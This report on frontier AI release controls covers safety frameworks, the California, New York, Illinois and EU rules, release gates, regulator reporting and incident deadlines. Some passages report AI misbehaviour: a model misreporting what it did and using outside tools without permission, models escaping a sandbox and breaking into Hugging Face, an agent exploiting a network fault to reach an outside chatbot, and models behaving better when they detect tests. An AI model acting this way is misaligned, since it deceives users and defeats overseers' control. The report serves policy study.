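# Release controls for frontier AI: reporting to regulators, disclosure to users, and re-evaluation after a model changes

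## From final evaluation to release: the basic parts

Release controls are the rules and procedures for deciding whether a company may release a new artificial intelligence (AI) model, who may use it, and what evidence those decisions require. They matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train at great expense and offer to businesses or the public. The abilities that make such a model useful in a software firm or a biology laboratory could also help somebody break into a power company's computers or make a pathogen. Since 2023, a number of developers have published safety frameworks, documents that describe how they test for such dangers and what they will do if they find them. At first, these commitments were not legally binding. The European Union and three American states have since passed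 laws that bear on them, so some may now be enforceable.

### The stages of release

A developer first trains a model by running an enormous amount of text, code and images through a neural network, adjusting the network's numerical parameters (its weights) slightly at every step so that it predicts the material better. Engineers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. After this stage, the network will continue almost any text, but it follows instructions poorly and refuses very little. In post-training, the developer trains it further on worked examples and graded attempts until it works as an assistant and turns down some dangerous requests.

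Testers then evaluate the model. They measure what it can do in the areas that worry them, for instance whether it gives a beginner real help toward a biological weapon. They also attack the safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and access limits that lower the risk. The final evaluation is the last full round of tests before a release decision. It is still technically possible for the developer to train the model further afterwards, in which case the released version differs from the one the testers saw.

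Release usually happens in steps. The company's own staff tend to get the model first, to write code and run experiments. The company may then give access only to selected outsiders, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model in April 2026. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, the model's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own led the White House to consider government review before release, but the order it issued in June made such review voluntary. General release follows, through an app, a paid programming interface or a download of the weights. A developer cannot take back weights that strangers have downloaded, so the last effective check on an open model is the one before publication. Later updates may be small repairs or may amount to a different model under the same name.

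A release gate is the point at which a developer must decide, based on stated evidence, whether a model may go to the next group of users. Developers can set gates before internal use, limited access, general release and each update. Some also commit to stopping earlier. In late 2025, OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development for any model that reached its "Critical" level of capability, regardless of release plans.

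When a law's release requirements apply depends on how it defines deployment. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets an outsider use, change or copy it, or build it into other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This covers a restricted release to business customers, but not sharing the model with an outside laboratory for testing. Internal use never counts as deployment, but a large developer's framework must still describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", a phrase the statute does not define.

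The key event in European law is "placing on the market", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* defines as first making a model available in the Union, by whatever channel. The Commission also counts purely internal use if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. Even before a model is finished, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a training run will cross the Act's computing threshold.

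### What a safety framework contains

The evaluation group METR proposed the idea of such a framework in 2023, and the first appeared that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by the end of 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The earliest frameworks came before the Seoul summit, although people often credit all twelve to it.

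Most frameworks center on a conditional commitment. The developer names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk, and commits to running evaluations that would show whether a model has reached it. The developer also lists the safeguards that must be in place at that level and says what it will do if they are not, which is typically to hold the model back. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is a typical example. In the version METR examined, a model crosses the threshold if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI committed not to deploy such a model until the associated risks were "sufficiently minimized".

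Not every framework has all the parts. METR checked only whether each element appeared at all, which is a low bar. It found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting a deployment in all but those of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA. Eight developers, including Magic and NVIDIA, gave conditions for halting development, so only Cohere has neither kind. Only seven addressed elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. This gap matters because a threshold offers no protection if the test underestimates the model's ability. All twelve described safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the document.

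Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. In their ideal framework, if an indicator of danger crosses a measurable threshold, an indicator of protection must meet a matching one, and if it cannot, the developer pauses. Both thresholds should rest on an explicit statement of how much risk the company will accept, in terms of probability and harm. Every company scored below 25% on that statement. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they also calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up a good part of the shortfall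 without waiting for scientific advances.

### Six parts of an enforceable control

A sentence such as "we will test before release" in a developer's framework works as a control only if it is backed by six things: a trigger, a duty, evidence, a named decision-maker, someone able to check, and a consequence. If any one is missing, the developer can ship an untested or dangerous model without anyone being able to show a breach or act on it.

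The trigger is the event that starts the obligation, in this case the model's release. A company could try to avoid the obligation by calling a model a preview even after opening it to thousands of business customers, or by treating next month's retrained version as the same model, already released and tested. California's definition of "deploy" prevents the first. For the second, SB 53 requires a new public report when a model is "substantially modified", but each large developer decides which modifications are substantial and must describe how it decides.

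A developer could meet a duty to "test" a model by spending an afternoon asking it informal questions. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to the most important actions, including pausing development. A more serious gap is that a duty to test does not require acting on the results. A developer could run excellent tests, get an alarming result, and release the model anyway without breaking its commitment.

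If the duty is precise but the developer need not keep or show any record, outsiders cannot tell a model that passed from one that nobody tested. Useful evidence identifies the checkpoint, the tests, the results and the date, because a good result on one checkpoint may reveal little about another. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results by the day they deploy.

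Someone also has to decide whether to release the model. If the framework names no one, the company tends to release it on the planned date by default, and afterwards each team can blame another. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from most of the frameworks who had the final decision or a veto. The median company scored zero on having a dedicated executive risk officer, and only Anthropic documented anything close to one in detail.

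Checking a developer's claims takes access, skill and some independence from the developer. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero even on internal audit. A regulator that receives only the developer's own summary can perhaps confirm that it is internally consistent, but not that the tests happened as described. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering public bodies to verify their claims. On this view, how far the state can rely on companies depends on how well those bodies can verify what they say.

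The last part is a consequence for breaking a promise. Without one, a developer faces only embarrassment, which may be severe or negligible depending on what else is in the news. The state laws penalize large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks. But Stelling and colleagues point out that what would count as a violation under SB 53 remains legally unclear. This brings back the earlier problems, because a fine has little effect if the promise is too vague to break.

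Under a rule with all six parts, the safety team runs a published list of tests before anyone outside the company uses a model, or a version trained further since its last full evaluation. The team tests the exact version to be released and files the results. A named executive approves or refuses release in writing, against criteria fixed beforehand. An outside auditor may read the file and repeat the tests. Releasing a model without approval breaches the rule, and a regulator can fine the company for it.

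Nobody yet knows which tests belong on the list, and a rigid promise could lock in bad ones. This is a serious objection, but it applies mainly to the duty, since choosing tests and limits needs science that is still immature. Stelling and colleagues concede that discretion may be pragmatic while the technical questions stay open, and Ziosi describes policymakers as caught between acting too early, on poor evidence, and too late. The other five parts are hardly affected, because a company can name the person who decides, keep the record and let an auditor in without settling any question about AI. The scores are consistent with this. Best existing practice reaches 75% on governance and only 39% on analyzing risk, and the authors suggest that companies can borrow governance, but not risk analysis, from older industries.

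Enforceability is also different from safety, since a careful company may behave well under a vague framework. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents, not their conduct. The six parts measure whether anyone outside a company could tell if it stopped behaving well, and do something about it.

### The laws and their start dates

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. They target "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, when a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control. They place the heavier duties, including the framework, on "large" developers, those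 with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California's law took effect first (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a much-revised final version on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The revised text is *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). The Illinois duties take effect in two stages.

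The EU rule covers more models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the current text of the AI Act's classification rule, puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the Commission can also designate a model below that line. Revenue is not a criterion. Developers can show compliance through the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose Safety and Security chapter covers this class, or by other means that the Commission finds adequate.

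| Law | Whom it covers | When duties begin | Who receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | January 1, 2026 | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same thresholds | January 1, 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same thresholds | January 1, 2027 (disclosure statement); January 1, 2028 (framework and audit) | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incidents also to the Attorney General |
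| EU AI Act | Providers of models in the systemic-risk class | August 2, 2025; August 2, 2027 for models already on the market | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Same dates as the Act | AI Office |

The EU duties took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed other parts of the AI Act that summer but did not change this date, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. As of December 2026, the EU and California have rules in force, and rules in New York and Illinois will take effect within weeks.

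The compute and revenue thresholds leave gaps. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's presumption but outside all three state laws. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must publish a basic report on the model and disclose serious incidents, but no state requires it to produce a framework. None of the three state laws sets a level of risk above which a large developer may not release a model. Each requires the developer to write its own risk thresholds and comply with them, so the limits on release depend mostly on how the developer words them.

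## The release decision: what must be shown and who decides

At a release gate, a company uses test results to decide whether to release a model. Testers submit their evidence, and someone compares it with a threshold, allowing for error. A committee then makes a recommendation, an executive decides, and the company records its reasons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers most of these steps. California can hold OpenAI to it because the company has designated it as its safety framework under SB 53.

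OpenAI starts with automated tests that it can run on every model in scope. These tests use proxy tasks that resemble the dangerous task closely enough to be informative. A score below a threshold that OpenAI set in advance helps rule out a new degree of danger. A high score is less conclusive, since a model can do well on the proxy and still fail at the dangerous task. OpenAI then looks at evidence that takes longer to gather, such as attacks by human experts and evaluations by outside groups.

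OpenAI compares the results with three tiers of capability. In cyber offense, a Tier 1 model offers roughly what an attacker could find in public sources, or some technical help with known methods. A Tier 2 model removes the bottlenecks that stop small groups from running attacks at scale. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The tiers for loss of control, which concern a model's autonomy and its ability to deceive, are mostly "exploratory", and OpenAI expects to change them.

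To allow for error, OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools may draw out more later. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

OpenAI decides whether to release a model based on the residual risk once the safeguards for its tier are in place. If that risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has reduced the risk. The framework gives no figure for an acceptable level, and no description that would let an outsider recognize one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, made a similar complaint about an earlier OpenAI document, arguing that it was not much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance. OpenAI has since written fairly specific tiers, but the release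 test is still vague.

### The European rule: acceptable risk, with a margin

Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's Code of Practice, a developer must determine whether each severe risk from a model is acceptable, and whether the overall risk is. It does this with risk tiers, which it defines mainly by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. A developer can use other criteria instead of tiers for some risks, but not for the four the Code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation.

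The Code's requirement that tiers be measurable is demanding. METR found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks in their policies, while most other developers tend to describe their thresholds in prose. OpenAI's framework, which is also its public summary for the Code, has no tiers for harmful manipulation. The company argues that monitoring after release handles this risk better than testing before it. That may well be true, but the Code does not offer monitoring as an alternative to tiers. The fuller version that goes to the AI Office may include them.

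The requirement for an unreached tier already matters. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Its description of that level closely matches Tier 3, the highest tier in the May framework. If Astra belongs in Tier 3, OpenAI needs to write a fourth tier, because its framework would otherwise have no threshold to warn of a further rise in danger.

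A developer must also build a safety margin into its decision. The Code lists three sources of uncertainty that the margin has to take into account:

- The risk itself may change, for instance if the model's capabilities improve after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong. Testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have a poor record.
- The safeguards may work less well than expected, because people find ways to circumvent them or switch them off.

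Measure 4.2 applies to models still in training and to those already on sale. A developer may proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or the developer can foresee that they soon will not be, it must add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment before proceeding. Where necessary, it must also withhold the model, restrict who may have it, or recall it.

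Under Measure 7.2, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the margins it used, and describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, if the case for release depends on a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, one such condition would be that somebody publishes a reliable way around the filter. A developer that has written this down cannot easily claim later that the bypass was unforeseen, and anyone who reads the justification knows what to watch for. The developer sends the justification to the AI Office in the Model Report but does not have to wait for approval.

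### A worked example

The Code does not prescribe a formula for the margin, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose a company will accept at most 20 successes in every 1,000 determined attempts to get dangerous help from its model. The model completes 30% of the dangerous test tasks with its safeguards off, and 4% of attempts get past the safeguards when they are on. The measured success rate is 0.30 × 0.04 = 0.012, or 12 per 1,000, which is well below the limit.

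The company then allows for error. It plans more training before launch, which it expects to raise the model's success rate on the tasks by a tenth. Outside testers have usually achieved success rates a fifth higher than its own staff did with the same models. Attackers also learn, so the company assumes that the safeguards will fail on 6% of attempts rather than 4%. Together, these allowances multiply the measured risk by 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.98, which raises it to about 24 per 1,000, so the model fails.

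To pass with that margin, a model's measured rate must be no more than 20 ÷ 1.98, or about 10 per 1,000. The company could meet this limit by improving its filters until only 3% of attempts get past them. The measured rate would then be 9 per 1,000 and the adjusted rate just under 18.

If the company had chosen a margin of 1.5, any model measuring up to 13 per 1,000 would have passed, including the original one. Whoever picks the margin can therefore decide whether a model is released without changing the threshold or the tests. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". Multiplying the three allowances assumes that the errors are independent. A model that recognizes tests and behaves better during them could distort the measurements of both its abilities and its safeguards, and then even a margin of 1.98 might be too small.

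### Who can overrule whom

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the older and broader of its frameworks, sets out three roles. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so it can launch a model against the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions. It is a stronger check, because OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

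OpenAI Ireland Limited is legally the provider of OpenAI's models in the EU, and under the governance framework its board of directors also oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". The framework has no rule for what happens if the Irish directors object to a launch that the American leadership has approved. They carry the legal responsibility, so they could presumably refuse to put the model on the European market, but the framework does not commit the company to accept their refusal.

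Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the directors. The policy gave neither body a formal veto over a particular release. Anthropic, which describes the framework as voluntary, has since revised it several times. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. The company's August risk report lists changes to governance and review, so some details of these roles may have changed.

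The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, provides for a review of the safety argument before the external launch of any model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. The review also covers large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Corporate governance bodies give the approval, and the previous version named the company's AGI Safety Council as an example. A committee can be harder for one executive to overrule, but it is also harder to hold accountable because no single person signs the approval.

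None of these frameworks gives safety staff the final decision on release. At OpenAI, and under Anthropic's 2025 policy, that decision belonged to executives who were also responsible for revenue. This is reasonable to defend, since the chief executive can actually stop a launch, and a safety officer with a veto might face pressure to use it rarely. But it makes the board committee's independence important, because the committee is the only internal check above the people with the most to gain from a launch.

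### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the day the Journal's report appeared, and the model had fallen short of the company's safety standard, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t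 Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it tended to behave, and neither fault is a dangerous capability of the kind that most thresholds describe. Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity a few weeks before, and OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards. Jain's explanation compared GPT-6.1 Astra with the previous model. Such a comparison is practical because the company can run the same tests on both models and see which does better, but it cannot show that the previous model was safe enough.

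The decision is good evidence that a company can hold back a finished product for safety reasons, at some cost to itself, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's governance framework works. The framework's loss-of-control tiers cover what a model can do, such as evade detection, and the document sets no limit on how often a model may mislead its users. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra anyway, a regulator would have struggled to show that the company had broken a written promise. Zeff calls the case rare. It also followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control, and OpenAI might decide differently in a year with fewer incidents and less public attention.

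### Safety cases and staged reviews

On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines for making such decisions more rigorously. The paper proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from graded attempts. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case of the sort used in aviation and nuclear power, which is a complete argument from evidence that the risk is low enough. OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that the argument is harder to make for AI models than for aircraft, because new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

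A safety case commits its author to a chain of claims, so a critic can look for the weakest one, whereas a table of test scores leaves readers to work out what the scores imply. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) largely takes the form of a safety case. Its section on misalignment, where models pursue aims their developers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment unnoticed by Anthropic is "very unlikely". Claim 6 is that if such misalignment did exist, the company's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

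The argument therefore depends mostly on Claim 3. Anthropic supports it with four smaller claims, drawn from its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. Each claim alone shows only that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent. The report also lists as a limitation that models may notice they are being evaluated more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken the alignment tests and perhaps some of the other evidence. Readers can find all this because the report lays out the argument in steps, but Anthropic both wrote and judged the argument.

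OpenAI described its own reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or decline to release the model.

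The evidence required for a model depends on the stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think that alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Before staff can use a model for ordinary work, the company tests whether it tries to bypass security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it tends to behave. These tests matter because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before public release, the model undergoes further evaluations and automated attacks. The most capable models also undergo outside tests and a second review of the monitoring alerts raised during employee use.

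The case for the earlier gates comes from an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so even a strict gate at public launch would not have applied to it.

Even under the new process, review by the Safety Advisory Group is apparently optional. 日本時事新聞 reports that the group "may" examine the decision at each stage, with the board committee supervising. A decision to stop also has to take effect quickly. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, but staff didn't stop the job for about two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off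 a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

### Should a government decide instead?

In every procedure so far, the company that built the model approves its release. Under a licensing system, the developer would submit its evidence to a public authority and could not launch until the authority agreed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an agency of this kind to a Senate committee in May 2023. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body later that year. In 2025 they introduced a bill that would bar developers from releasing an advanced system unless they took part in a federal evaluation program.

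New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers would still have decided whether to release a model, without needing a license, but the state would have set the limit, and the attorney general could have sued a company for crossing it. The governor agreed to sign the bill only if it was rewritten to resemble California's law, and the final text of March 2026 does not include the prohibition.

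The federal government nearly adopted its own review after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. News outlets reported in May 2026 that the White House had cancelled the plan, and its June order left such review voluntary.

The argument for government approval starts from incentives. A company loses revenue when it refuses a release, while other people bear most of the harm if it wrongly approves one. Safety measures also add ongoing costs, such as the roughly 20% computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company also controls the staff who produce the evidence. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, outsiders had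 no say over the team. Governments also have knowledge that companies lack. OpenAI concedes in its governance framework that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting.

However, a licensing authority would need a standard to apply, and there is not yet a scientific one that experts agree on. It would have to compete with the companies it regulates to hire people who can judge frontier models, and it would probably still depend on those companies for most of its data. The developers of GPT-6.1 Astra planned to launch it barely a month after rating its predecessor. At that pace, a review lasting several months would delay each model until after its successor was ready. Officials also tend to get more blame for a disaster they permitted than for a useful product they delayed, which pushes them toward refusal. Large companies could afford applications more easily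 than new ones. A government could also use its power to refuse licenses for reasons other than safety.

Self-approval is faster and leaves the decision to the people who know the model best. They sometimes refuse to release a model, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But the public learns of a refusal only if the company confirms it or someone tells a newspaper, and it cannot count how often doubtful models were approved.

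The objections to licensing are mostly that developers would have to queue for approval and that there is no standard for granting it. These objections have less force against New York's original prohibition, which would have created no queue, and courts already apply standards such as "unreasonable" risk in negligence cases. But a court would usually consider the question only after release, which is too late if thousands of people have downloaded the model's weights or a catastrophe has occurred. A public body with the right to test models before release, and the power to halt a launch in an extreme case, would partly solve this problem without having to approve every release.

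OpenAI now wants Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment. But a right to evaluate a model does not include a right to block its release. If a public evaluator found a serious danger but had no power to delay the launch, the executives who make the release decision today would still make it.

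## What developers must report to regulators

None of the regulators described so far can block a launch, so their influence depends on what developers must tell them and how soon. The EU requires much more than the American states do. Its AI Office receives a confidential file on each model at about the time of release. For released models, the states rely mostly on public transparency reports. Privately, they collect only summaries of the risk from models in internal use, notices of serious incidents and, in New York and Illinois, a statement of who owns the company.

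### The European Model Report

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the European Commission's Code of Practice set out the contents of this file, the Model Report. The developer must describe the model's architecture, abilities and tendencies, how it trained the model, and how the model differs from its others on the market. It lists the versions it will offer or use, with any differences in their safeguards. It also supplies the principles the model should follow, how the model should rank them, and the topics it should refuse. The report must also include the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a user starts typing. Without it, the AI Office could not tell how much of a model's caution came from training and how much from the prompt, which the developer can edit quickly.

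To support its justification for accepting the risks, the developer must give regulators every evaluation result relevant to the severe risks. It explains how it ran and scored the tests, how it tried to draw out the model's abilities and, where this applies, how people did on the same tasks. It also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model's full abilities without them, which shows how much the case for release depends on the safeguards.

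Developers must submit at least five random samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs from each relevant evaluation. These let officials read what the model did instead of relying on a score, but five samples will usually miss a rare fault. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, five samples have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including it. If it appears in one run out of a hundred, the chance is about 5%, and the AI Office would need 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The Code lets the office ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples. Developers must also include any transcript that materially shaped their view of a risk, though they decide which transcripts those were.

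The file must include reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. A developer that used no outside evaluator must justify the omission.

The report also includes a high-level account of how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months and how its future models may differ. The developer must report anything that materially changes the wider picture of risk, such as a more efficient architecture or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. These parts of the report are the most likely to help a regulator prepare for a danger, but they are also the easiest to write vaguely.

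Measure 7.7 requires the developer to give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. The developer may redact only what national security law requires. It can send the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay. The interim report need only contain the justification and the changes to the wider risk picture. The AI Office may therefore have the developer's conclusion without the test results, samples or system prompt for up to three weeks while the public is already using the model, a delay that would be too long for a model with open weights.

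Developers must keep some material, such as a detailed description of the model's architecture, for at least ten years after launch, but need to provide it only if the AI Office asks. Smaller companies may give less detail. All signatories must update the report when something materially undermines the case for accepting the risks, and must give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

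### Models that only the company uses

The states require no private file of this kind, but they do require reporting on models that nobody outside the company can use. In California, a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its frontier models. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page through which the office accepts reports, contains the text of this requirement. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have made these assessments public. The legislature switched to confidential summaries in response to the bill's opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written days before the final vote.

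By default, developers must send regulators a summary every three months. A Californian developer can set another "reasonable" schedule if it does so in writing. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) requires the regulator to agree to any other schedule, and the Illinois law has a similar condition. A company could therefore probably switch to reporting twice a year in California by notifying the state, but it would have to ask New York and Illinois.

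The word "any" leaves a gap in all three laws, because a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. Large developers could hardly skip assessments altogether, since their frameworks must describe how they assess the risk from internal use. But no state sets a minimum standard for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that this kind of duty gives companies a reason to assess less often or less rigorously. New York's definitions also omit "internal use", so a developer might argue that testing an unreleased model does not count as using it.

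### Registration and ownership

From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. The New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to include the company's names and addresses and three contacts for official inquiries. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, and will often have none.

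New York companies renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership or other details change. The Illinois General Assembly adopted nearly the same rule, but with annual renewal. New York opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

Formally, this is the closest any state comes to a license, since operating without a statement is unlawful. But the statement doesn't cover what the model can do, and neither law lets officials reject it on safety grounds. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The main practical benefit is that officials will know who owns the company and whom to call in an emergency.

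### What counts as an incident, and how fast to report it

The three states define a "critical safety incident" identically. The New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
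- A frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Under the first of these categories, if a thief copied a frontier model's weights but nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it. The California committee's analysis lists limiting some categories to cases of actual harm as one of the concessions to the bill's opponents.

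The EU AI Act also defines a "serious incident" by harm. Article 3 covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code's reporting deadlines add serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights by an outsider or by the model itself, even if nobody is hurt.

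| Law | Event | Deadline for first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights law | 15 days | Same |
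| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Developer discovers the incident |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Developer has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Developer discovers the risk |

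The "reasonable belief" test in New York and Illinois makes it harder for a company to postpone its reporting deadline by keeping an internal investigation open. The 24-hour rule is weaker than it looks because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have happened. A model that has escaped and could soon kill someone falls under the rule only if it also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes.

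The reports also differ in depth. A Californian report has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could truthfully cover all four in a few sentences. The statute's text is available on CounselStack, a legal database.

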